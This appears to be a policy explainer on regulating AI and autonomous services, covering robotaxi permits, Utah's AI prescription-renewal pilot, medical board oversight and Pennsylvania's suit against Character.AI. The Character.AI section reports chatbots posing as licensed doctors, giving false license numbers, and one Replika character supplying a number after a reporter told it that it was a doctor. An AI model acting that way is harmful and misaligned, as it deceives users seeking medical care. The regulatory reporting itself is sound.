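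Tesla has been driving its Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn without a city permit, and city officials learned of the cars by seeing them on the road. The department told Khalifeh that Tesla was testing a driver assistance system, which needs a person's constant attention, rather than an autonomous one. The rule defines autonomous vehicle technology as capable of "part or all" of the driving, which seems broad enough to cover Tesla's system. But only companies that already have the state's approval for testing need a city permit. Tesla therefore faced none of the supervision that Waymo went through for months with a specialist at the wheel, even though Tesla's cars also had a person at the wheel.

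### Airport permits

A city that owns an airport can act as a landlord as well as a regulator. San Francisco International Airport (SFO) turned Waymo down in 2023, according to EV Magazine's *Why is Waymo bringing Autonomous EVs to Airports?*. In March 2025, SFO let the company map the airport's roads under a 30-day agreement, and in September it signed a three-phase pilot permit.

| Stage at SFO | Who drove | Who could ride |
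|---|---|---|
| Mapping | A person, in no more than two vehicles at a time | No public passengers |
| Phase 1 | The system, with a trained specialist behind the wheel | Not specified |
| Phase 2 | The system alone | Waymo employees and designated airport staff |
| Phase 3 | The system alone | Paying customers |

The third phase began with selected customers on January 29, 2026, ten and a half months after the mapping started (SFO, 2026). The airport's phases resemble California's own staged permits, although the state had already allowed Waymo to carry paying passengers without a driver. The airport wanted to see the system work on its own roads, where traffic is dense and many drivers don't know the way.

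Some of the conditions had little to do with how the car drives. During mapping, Waymo had to supply tracking data through the airport's existing geofence, a virtual boundary that registers vehicles as they cross it, according to the San Francisco Mayor's Office (2025). Mission Local (2025) reported that the permit also banned using autonomous vehicles to move "commercial goods" on airport property. The ban has no obvious benefit for passengers, but it protects the work of delivery drivers, many of whom belong to the Teamsters union, which commented on the agreement when the mayor announced it. In New York, concern for drivers' jobs applied to the whole program, while the airport addressed a similar concern in one clause and let the passenger service go ahead.

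The airport also chose where passengers would meet the cars. When service opened, Waymo had to use the Rental Car Center, which travelers reach from the terminals by the airport's AirTrain. Garry's List, an advocacy site that supports Waymo, argued that the company should have access to the domestic garage on the same terms as Uber and Lyft. It pointed out that the Airport Commission could change this without new legislation. The airport's announcement gave no reason for the choice, though the airport might reasonably have wanted to start somewhere less crowded. When a condition is unexplained, a company can't tell what evidence would get it lifted.

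Airports also have some reason to cooperate, because one that withholds a permit may lose passengers to a nearby airport that grants one. When San Francisco signed Waymo's permit, the company already served Phoenix's main airport and had announced earlier that month that it would soon begin driverless operations at San José's, KQED reported.

### Robots on the sidewalk

Cities have a more direct role with delivery robots, because the robots travel on city-managed sidewalks. In December 2017, after one supervisor proposed a complete ban, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors restricted the robots to testing under city permits. Each company could run up to three at once, with no more than nine in the whole city. The robots could go no faster than 3 miles per hour, and a human operator had to stay within 30 feet.

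The caps limit crowding, which a safety test of a single robot would miss. Dozens of slow robots could make a wide sidewalk difficult for someone in a wheelchair, even if one robot may be harmless there. But requiring an operator within 30 feet of every robot removes most of the savings from automating the delivery, so a company could test under these terms but hardly build a business. Pennsylvania chose very different terms in 2020, when a state law allowed delivery robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel on sidewalks at up to 12 miles per hour.

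### Cities without a veto

San Francisco had much less control over robotaxis than over delivery robots. After the California Public Utilities Commission set its terms for paid driverless rides in 2020, the city's transportation agencies, SFMTA and SFCTA, asked it to reconsider in their *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*. In 2023, city officials spent months asking the commission to delay its vote on round-the-clock service by Waymo and Cruise. The Verge reported that the transit agency and the fire and police departments had all complained to the commission, and that officials cited cars that blocked buses and obstructed emergency vehicles.

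The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one on August 10, 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco* (2023). It said both companies had met the state's requirements. Its president, Alice Busching Reynolds, said the decision had to rest on the evidence and "on the proper scope of our authority".

Within days of the vote, Cruise had trouble with emergency crews, as the city had warned. The city had no permit of its own to restrict, so it could only complain to the state, whose emergency zones did not take effect until almost three years later. With a local permit, the city could within weeks have required a staffed telephone line or kept the cars away from fire stations.

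A local veto would also have had drawbacks. In 2023 San Francisco's officials opposed Waymo's expansion as well as Cruise's, and a city with the power to refuse might have kept out both. Waymo's figures have since shown its cars having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Public opinion also improved once people had used the service, and a refusal in 2023 would have prevented much of that use. According to Garry's List, support now stands at 67 percent of the city's voters, and net favorability has risen 45 points since 2023.

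The CPUC, the state regulator, opened a new rulemaking on driverless passenger service in August 2025, and San Francisco's transportation agency was still filing arguments in February 2026 (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had no more success with its protest, and Waymo opened its service there to anyone with the app in October 2026, according to the company's *From the road* (2026).

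Texas goes further than California and has barred cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles since 2017. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reported that Waymo began driverless commercial service in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on the same day in February 2026. Waymo didn't have to negotiate terms with each city. But the company has acknowledged that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses loading children in Austin, according to Jefferson's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Austin had no permit it could use to keep the cars off school routes at loading times until Waymo fixed the problem, as a city with New York's powers could have done.

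### Local consent in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national government can permit an automated service that resembles a taxi or private hire car only if the local taxi licensing authority consents. In London that authority is Transport for London, which also runs the buses and the Underground. This requirement matters to Waymo, which included London in its expansion plans for 2026, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026).

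The arrangement separates two decisions that the arguments in New York and San Francisco tended to mix together. National authorities judge whether the vehicle can drive itself safely, and the local authority decides whether to accept the service in its area. A council that refuses doesn't have to prove the car is dangerous, and its refusal doesn't stop the service elsewhere. But a company may need many consents to serve one urban area. For example, Greater Manchester's ten boroughs have each licensed their own taxis, and a refusal by one in the middle could leave a gap in the service area.

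New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed something similar for the state outside New York City. Cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have chosen to join driverless pilots, and companies would have paid $1 million to take part. The governor withdrew the plan in February 2026, and her office said it lacked support. An alliance of labor unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber had opposed it, Jefferson reported. By September no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in New York State. Cities that might have wanted the service could not get it by consenting to it, because the state had not made it legal.

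### Local knowledge and its price

Cities argue that a statewide permit may not account for differences in local streets. Schwartz told THE CITY that New York has aggressive pedestrians, many older residents, and bicycles traveling at 5 to 30 miles per hour. A system with a good record in Phoenix may not have encountered that mix. Waymo replied that its New York testing had "strong foundational similarities" with its operations in San Francisco and elsewhere. A supervised demonstration in each neighborhood could test that claim and would cost much less than repeating the whole safety assessment.

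Cities also have reason to act before a service becomes popular. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, warned that companies arriving before the rules exist "will shape what the policies will be". Uber's history in New York supports that view. When lawmakers considered limiting the number of Ubers in 2015, the company used its app to warn riders of 25-minute waits. The measure never passed, and the number grew to more than 80,000, according to Khalifeh.

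Companies object to different terms in every city. Waymo has asked for a "statewide framework" in New York. A fleet that crosses several city boundaries in an hour can't sensibly follow different driving rules in each. Large companies can negotiate with dozens of cities, but a new competitor may not be able to.

Delay also affects people who have no say in the negotiation. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York said that human drivers sometimes turn away blind riders with service dogs. If robotaxis are also safer, each year of refusal leads to some avoidable injuries. Taxi drivers would lose income if robotaxis were allowed, and a city that licenses those drivers has a legitimate interest in their welfare. But a testing permit is a poor way to protect their income, because it can delay robotaxis without giving drivers any money or training. A city council could provide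 both and would have to defend the cost in public.

Conditions about particular places and times avoid much of this conflict. A city knows where its fire engines leave the station and which curbs fill up when a theater lets out, and it can base permit conditions on those facts without judging the driving software. It can also change these conditions quickly when residents complain. Refusing the service is a much larger decision, and elected officials are better placed than a transportation department to make it openly. In Washington, D.C., the council makes that decision. Its bill to allow autonomous vehicles stalled in committee in November 2026 over jobs and public safety (Collins 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

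## What happened when Utah let an AI renew prescriptions?

Unlike the council in Washington, D.C., Utah's legislature let a small state office decide whether to allow a new AI service. In October 2025 the office signed a regulatory mitigation agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, so that the company's software could renew prescriptions. Doctors would approve every renewal at first and later check only a sample. Around August 2026, seven months after the state announced the program, doctors were still approving every renewal.

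### The office and its power

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149. A company in any industry can apply to the office with a plan for deploying an AI product safely. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that the program is for products without a "good regulatory pathway" (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The law may be unclear about these products or forbid them outright.

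According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant an agreement without approval from the head of the agency that regulates the industry. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's licensing laws for doctors, pharmacists and many other occupations.

JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two earlier agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers and the other for a system that helps diagnose certain dental conditions. Doctronic went further and asked to let its software make a decision that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

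### What the state agreed not to enforce

The division promised three things in the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed with Doctronic. It will not treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It will not enforce certain telehealth rules against the software, as long as the software meets the others. And it will not discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software decided, if the doctor relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient.

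The promise to doctors matters more as supervision loosens. In the later stages, a prescription could reach the pharmacy under the name of a doctor who had not yet seen it. Doctronic would struggle to find willing doctors if each renewal put their licenses at risk.

Like other specific permits, the agreement protects Doctronic only while the company follows its terms. Doctronic cannot transfer the protection to another company without the office's consent. Most of the terms come from Doctronic's proposal, which became binding when the parties attached it to the agreement.

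The office's director can amend that proposal in writing after consulting the division. If Doctronic breaks a term, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and an inadequate plan voids the agreement. Because the office can also end the agreement at will, it can tell Doctronic to accept a new condition or lose the agreement's protection, without the notice that California's DMV normally has to give. The state can easily correct a mistake this way, but Doctronic has little protection if officials change their minds for a bad reason.

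### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient creates a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and then photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the name, drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

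The software next asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses and any lab tests the treatment requires, and checks the patient's other medicines for dangerous interactions. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must send the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or something suggests a risk to the patient. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

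The software may not change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Its list of permitted drugs, about 190 to 192 by published counts, includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. Patients can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they have to see a clinician, in person or by video.

Besides the monthly figures on approvals and denials, Doctronic must report complaints and send the office a random selection of successful and unsuccessful cases. It may not sell patients' data, even with the names removed. It also needs written permission to mention the agreement in advertising, which keeps it from presenting the test as a state endorsement.

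### Three stages of review

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

In the third stage Doctronic must also analyze escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

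Press and legal accounts have described these stages in different ways. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that an AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", although a doctor had to approve every renewal. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) wrote that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions. That is a weaker condition than 250 patients, because many patients take several drugs. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, described a much stricter condition, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 renewals.

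Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would sample only 10 percent of cases in the second stage, which would be a large cut in supervision if the state had agreed to it. But in April 2026 officials still said that a doctor would review each prescription in that stage soon after the software issued it.

The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no score the software must reach to move from one stage to the next. Read literally, the agreement lets Doctronic advance once it has served enough patients. Officials have since said that the company must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but they have not given a figure.

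### The first five months

The program went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. Until then, the main evidence about the software came from a study by Doctronic's own staff, who compared its conclusions with those of doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits and found the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent. The study tested diagnosis of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug.

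Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The first stage reasonably answers part of this criticism, because it produces that data while a doctor can still stop a bad renewal. But the state agreed to a path toward unsupervised renewals before it had any results.

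In May the state published figures for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the rest. Doctors agreed with 69 percent of the referrals and found the other 31 percent overly cautious.

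| What the software did | What the doctor thought | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6.5% |
| Escalated to a doctor | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalated to a doctor | Found it too cautious | 8.7% |

The software and the first doctor therefore agreed on about 85 percent of requests. Officials have described the system as generally overcautious, but it erred only slightly more often in that direction. For every four requests it escalated unnecessarily, it would have renewed three that a doctor thought needed more information.

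The state also published a higher agreement rate. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the renewals the software recommended. In the remaining cases, about 2 percent of all requests, the software would have renewed a prescription that neither doctor would have renewed on the same information. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it excluded the renewals the first doctor had approved, some of which a second doctor might not have approved.

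The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewing doctor might not have known anything was missing. So a high agreement rate is better evidence that the software reasons well from a patient's answers than that it asks the right questions.

Three published accounts draw on the state's data sheet, from Fierce Healthcare, TechTarget and the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Doc in a Box*, 2026). None gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Under the agreement, the first stage covers 250 patients, and Doctronic was still in it months later, so the results probably come from fewer than 250 people, some of whom renewed several drugs. If there were 250 requests, the software would have recommended 180 renewals. The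 first doctor would have wanted more information in about 16 of those, and both doctors in about five, so a few cases either way would noticeably change the results.

The disagreements do not seem to have been dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to it. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement on a published scale, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

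Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but if the software refers fewer patients to doctors, it may also miss more who need one. Under the agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep improving its system, and no provision restarts the count of 250 patients after a major change. The company could finish the first stage with one version and begin the second with another, much as a robotaxi company in California can install new driving software without a new permit.

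### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the office to suspend the program immediately. They wrote that a renewal is a medical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and consider whether the dose is still right. A patient who keeps renewing without that check can stay on the wrong treatment for years. They also objected that they learned of the program only after it had started.

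Their letter dates the agreement to January 6, 2026, but that was the day of the public announcement. The parties had signed more than ten weeks earlier. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share its results with the state medical board and had presented the program as a chance for the board to learn, but nobody had involved the board in the planning.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the division's director, Mark Steinagel, replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and the office had adopted many of their suggestions. They noted that the board only advises the division and that 3 of its 14 members had not signed. They complained that the board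 had acted outside a public meeting, contrary to the purpose of the state's open meetings law.

The point about review was a good reason not to stop the program that week. A doctor could already block bad renewals, so suspending the program would have prevented few if any of them, and it would have cut off data that both sides needed. But the more serious part of the board's concern was what should happen when the doctor's approval was no longer required, and the reply did not settle that. The experts' earlier review also did not make up for leaving out the board. Its chair, Alan Smith, a family physician, later told the Associated Press that its members had in effect heard "no, you don't have a say in it".

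The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board on June 25. It urged the board to oppose any move to unsupervised renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe, effective and fair to different groups of patients, but it did not ask for a suspension. It argued that agreement rates alone could not show this, because a system can match doctors in most cases and still miss something important. It also warned that doctors tend to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If that happened in Utah, the 91 percent figure would overstate how often a doctor working alone would have reached the same decision.

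Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had raised a different problem in a March commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reported that she found the agreement unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the software's mistakes hurt patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes its product after approval and nobody examines the new version as closely as the first.

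### What the state changed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) answered much of the criticism 16 days after the board's letter, starting with medical records. The software had access to Surescripts records of which drugs a patient had received, but not to the lab results, blood pressure readings or doctor's notes that might show why a drug was no longer suitable.

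The office considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain each patient's records, or else give the patient a free video visit with a doctor. It could require Doctronic only to recommend these steps and record the reason if the patient declined both. Or it could leave the agreement unchanged. It chose the second option.

The office's main reason was that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal too. Utah pharmacists can already give some patients a 30-day emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records, and busy clinics approve many renewals without much individual review. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude some of them. The office conceded that the comparison was imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and past records are most useful for long-term illness.

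The office also argued that a strict rule would add little safety, because the list already left out the drugs for which full records matter most. Its own proposals weaken that argument, because they called for tests for four drugs that had been on the list from the start. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the related drug clopidogrel, the office wanted current lab results on file and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Recommending records to everyone but requiring tests for particular drugs is still a sensible compromise, because it applies the stricter rule where missing information is most dangerous.

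The memorandum also exposed a gap in patients' protection. The agreement preserved their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Dinsmore gives the price as $4 a renewal, so the cap would nearly always have been $200. A court might not have enforced those terms, but they could have discouraged an injured patient from suing. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

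Boyd later showed the board a list of changes in slides titled *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*. The changes included outside validation of Doctronic's data, better access to records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. The memorandum had proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the state had removed several drugs, including one for that condition. For other drugs, the slides list only a "clarification of process", so it is unclear whether every lab test and visit in the memorandum became binding.

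The office also set up a joint working group with the board, Boyd told Fierce Healthcare, and a separate advisory group on AI in health care that includes Mello. The board did not get its suspension, but within a few weeks its objections led to more specific conditions than the state had negotiated in the original agreement. The outside validation is probably the most valuable change, because until then the state had been judging the software on figures from the company that sells it.

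### A new prescription for acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah approved a program that goes beyond renewals. Software from Nolla Health can issue a patient's first prescription for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew existing prescriptions | Issue new prescriptions for acne |
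| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | A short list of skin treatments |
| A doctor approves each one first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| After that | Monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| When the 12 months begin | When the parties sign | When customers can use the service |

Nolla's software has a harder decision than Doctronic's in one respect, because it has to recognize when a rash is not acne, whereas Doctronic's patients already have a diagnosis from a clinician. Yet doctors will review every decision for only 500 Nolla patients, compared with 1,250 for Doctronic. The shorter review is defensible because Nolla's program covers one condition with a few possible treatments, so a hundred patients will test each treatment many times. Doctronic's first 250 patients average little more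 than one for each drug on its list. A mistake with an acne cream is also likely to do less harm than one with a blood thinner.

Doctronic's 12 months began when the parties signed, so about two had passed before its first patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which refers to Nolla by its legal name, Magic Health, fixes this problem by starting Nolla's 12 months when the company opens to customers. One change is less favorable to patients. Doctronic's agreement expressly preserves the legal remedies of anyone its software harms, while the matching clause in Nolla's covers people who are "physically harmed". Someone with another kind of loss would have to rely on a more general clause that keeps all other laws in force.

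Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, also have pilots in Utah, and the hospital systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the effort, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Legion's program renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the program by citing a shortage of mental health care that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access.

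The office has asked the licensing board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals. The office can negotiate a few agreements one by one, with experts going through each list of drugs. Negotiating 40 that way would be much harder, and a small office might copy old terms into new agreements without checking that they fit. Standard terms for low-risk uses, closer to a general permit, would leave more time for difficult proposals.

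### Where Doctronic stands now

In July 2026 Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare found it still in the first stage, and neither the company nor the state has announced a move to the second. The slow start has drawbacks as well as benefits. In its three-month update, the office had no solid evidence that the program was helping patients, because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. If the software can safely keep people from running out of medicine, every month in the first stage delays that benefit. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their drugs as prescribed, although nobody knows how many of those deaths easier renewals would prevent.

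The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October 2026. If Doctronic asked at least 30 days before then, the state could extend the agreement once, by up to 12 months, to October 2027 at the latest.

Boyd's slides for the board list four possible replacements for such agreements. AI systems could work under a doctor's supervision, or earn their own license after a "digital residency". The state could also require evidence from clinical trials, or monitor each system for as long as it is in use. The legislature would probably have to write any of these into law. If it does nothing, Doctronic's software will lose its permission when the agreement expires, however well it has performed.

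## What can medical boards require of AI through doctors' licenses?

Utah needed a special agreement with Doctronic because American states reserve medical decisions for licensed people. In California, only a "natural person" with a license may practice medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A doctor who uses software still answers to the state medical board for the patient's care, so the board can influence how doctors use AI even though it has no power over most of the companies that make it.

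### The doctor answers for the tool

Medical boards judge doctors by the standard of care. In California, this means the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful doctors would ordinarily use in similar circumstances. Doctors there may use AI and treat patients without a live conversation if the care meets that standard. They still need an appropriate examination and a medical reason before prescribing a drug.

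The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents 71 boards, addressed AI in April 2024 in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The guidance says that boards regulate doctors, not tools, and that a doctor who uses AI should answer for any harm. The closer a tool comes to practicing medicine, the more closely a board should look at how the doctor used it. The guidance is not binding, as JD Supra notes, but many boards use it as a starting point.

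Under the guidance, doctors should have a reason for following or rejecting an AI's advice. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects the advice should write down why. If the algorithm is too complex to explain, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer and explain why acting on that answer met the standard of care.

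The request for an interpretation is hard to meet because researchers cannot fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular answer. A doctor's explanation may be little more than a plausible guess. The medical reasons for acting on the answer are more useful, because a doctor can give them and a board can check them.

### From a complaint to a sanction

Suppose a hospital's software recommends the usual dose of a blood thinner for a patient who needs a lower dose because their kidneys are failing. The doctor signs the order, the patient bleeds badly, and the family complains to the medical board.

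An investigator would typically collect the patient's chart and ask the doctor to respond. A second doctor in the same field would then consider whether a careful colleague would have checked the patient's kidney function before ordering the drug. If so, the first doctor fell below the standard, and the fact that the software suggested the dose is little defense. The doctor has a much stronger defense if the chart shows that they saw the kidney results and had a reason for the full dose. A chart with only a signature could lead to a second charge for poor records, which were the basis for 6 percent of all board discipline from 2015 to 2019.

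The case then ends in a dismissal, a settlement or a hearing. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024) lists penalties for misusing AI that range from a letter of concern, through fines and mandatory retraining, to loss of the license. A single careless signature would probably lead to a milder penalty.

The board generally cannot discipline the hospital that bought the software or the company that built it, because neither holds a doctor's license. The family can sue them, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may step in if the software counts as a medical device. The board may also struggle to learn what went wrong. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a medical regulators' journal, advises boards to investigate the data and the program as well as the doctor. The Federation wants developers to build tools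 that boards can audit, but it cannot require them to. The software may keep recommending the same dose to other doctors during the investigation.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organization, would put more of the responsibility on developers. Its policy, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), says that doctors should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety, and that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures. The policy is fair when no careful doctor could have spotted the error, but less persuasive when the kidney results were in the chart.

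Even if the threat of discipline makes doctors check more carefully, they will still miss some mistakes. The California board's analysis quotes a legislator's account of a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they had help from a systematically biased model. The standard of care can also shift, because it depends on what careful doctors ordinarily do. If most of them come to accept the software's doses without checking, a board will find it harder to fault a doctor who does the same.

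### What boards have added since 2024

New Mexico's board issued its AI policy in November 2024 and revised it in August 2025. It requires doctors who use AI in a patient's care to tell the patient that they are using it, what it does and who is responsible for the final decision. A doctor who fails to understand or oversee the AI may be guilty of unprofessional conduct. California's Medical Practice Act imposes no general duty to tell patients about AI, though another state law requires disclosure when generative AI writes certain messages about a patient's health.

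A California bill, AB 1979, would extend responsibility to institutions. As amended in July 2026, it would forbid hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to let AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional. It would also require these institutions to take reasonable steps to protect professionals' freedom to use their own judgment. In the blood thinner case, the hospital might then have to answer to its own regulator if, for example, it had pressed doctors to accept the software's doses. The medical board took a neutral position. Its staff expected modest running costs but warned of "possible major litigation costs" if the board had to seek an injunction. Litigation costs could make a board reluctant to act against a large company.

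All these rules are weakest when no doctor makes the decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has set up a working group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, particularly on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The group has not published any yet. Utah's promise not to discipline the doctors named on Doctronic's renewals removed one reason for those doctors to worry about the software's mistakes.

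### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

When no licensed doctor is involved, a board can use the rule against unlicensed practice. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose site Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, describes the case as the first by state regulators against a chatbot developer for practicing medicine without a license.

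The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator gathered the evidence by opening a free account, searching for "psychiatry" and choosing a character called Emilie, whose profile presented her as a doctor and the user as her patient. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false license number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

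Under Pennsylvania law, the board can seek an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt, but it still has to persuade the court that a company can practice medicine through a chatbot. Character Technologies could argue that its characters are fictional, and that an actor who plays a doctor does not practice medicine. Unlike the chatbot, though, an actor does not ask audience members about their symptoms and offer to assess them for medication. The company could also raise a free speech defense, but the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania recently upheld a licensing rule for telehealth doctors without applying strict First Amendment scrutiny, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*.

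The lawsuit did not immediately stop chatbots on other sites from claiming to be licensed. About a month later, a reporter found that characters on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania license numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose*). One character, on the companion app Replika, at first said it could not give medical advice but supplied a number after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test, which suggests that companies can prevent this behavior.

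Pennsylvania has a 12-member task force to look for more cases, and the public can report chatbots to the state by form, phone or email. According to the Shapiro Administration, the task force is also examining whether licensed professionals are misusing AI companions.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with no ruling yet reported in the Pennsylvania case. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a government's effort to enforce its safety laws. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what they would want from any buyer, including the removal of characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had failed to agree on terms with the company before it filed, but they now have another chance because the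 court would have to approve a sale of the business.

California has made such cases easier to bring. AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms that imply a licensed person is providing the care. The ban covers both advertising and what the system tells users, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law gives the relevant health licensing board jurisdiction, so it can act against a developer over a false title without proving that a chatbot practiced medicine.

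Seven states have gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). A ban can stop a chatbot from offering therapy even if users are told it is a machine. It protects people from bad treatment, but may also rule out supervised trials that could show whether some of these systems help.

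Illinois's law, passed in August 2025, also restricts how licensed therapists use AI, but *Governing AI for Mental Health* points out that the law does not cover physicians. If a psychologist and a psychiatrist used the same tool with the same patient, only the psychologist would face discipline under that law, a difference with no obvious basis in the patient's safety.

### Giving the AI its own license

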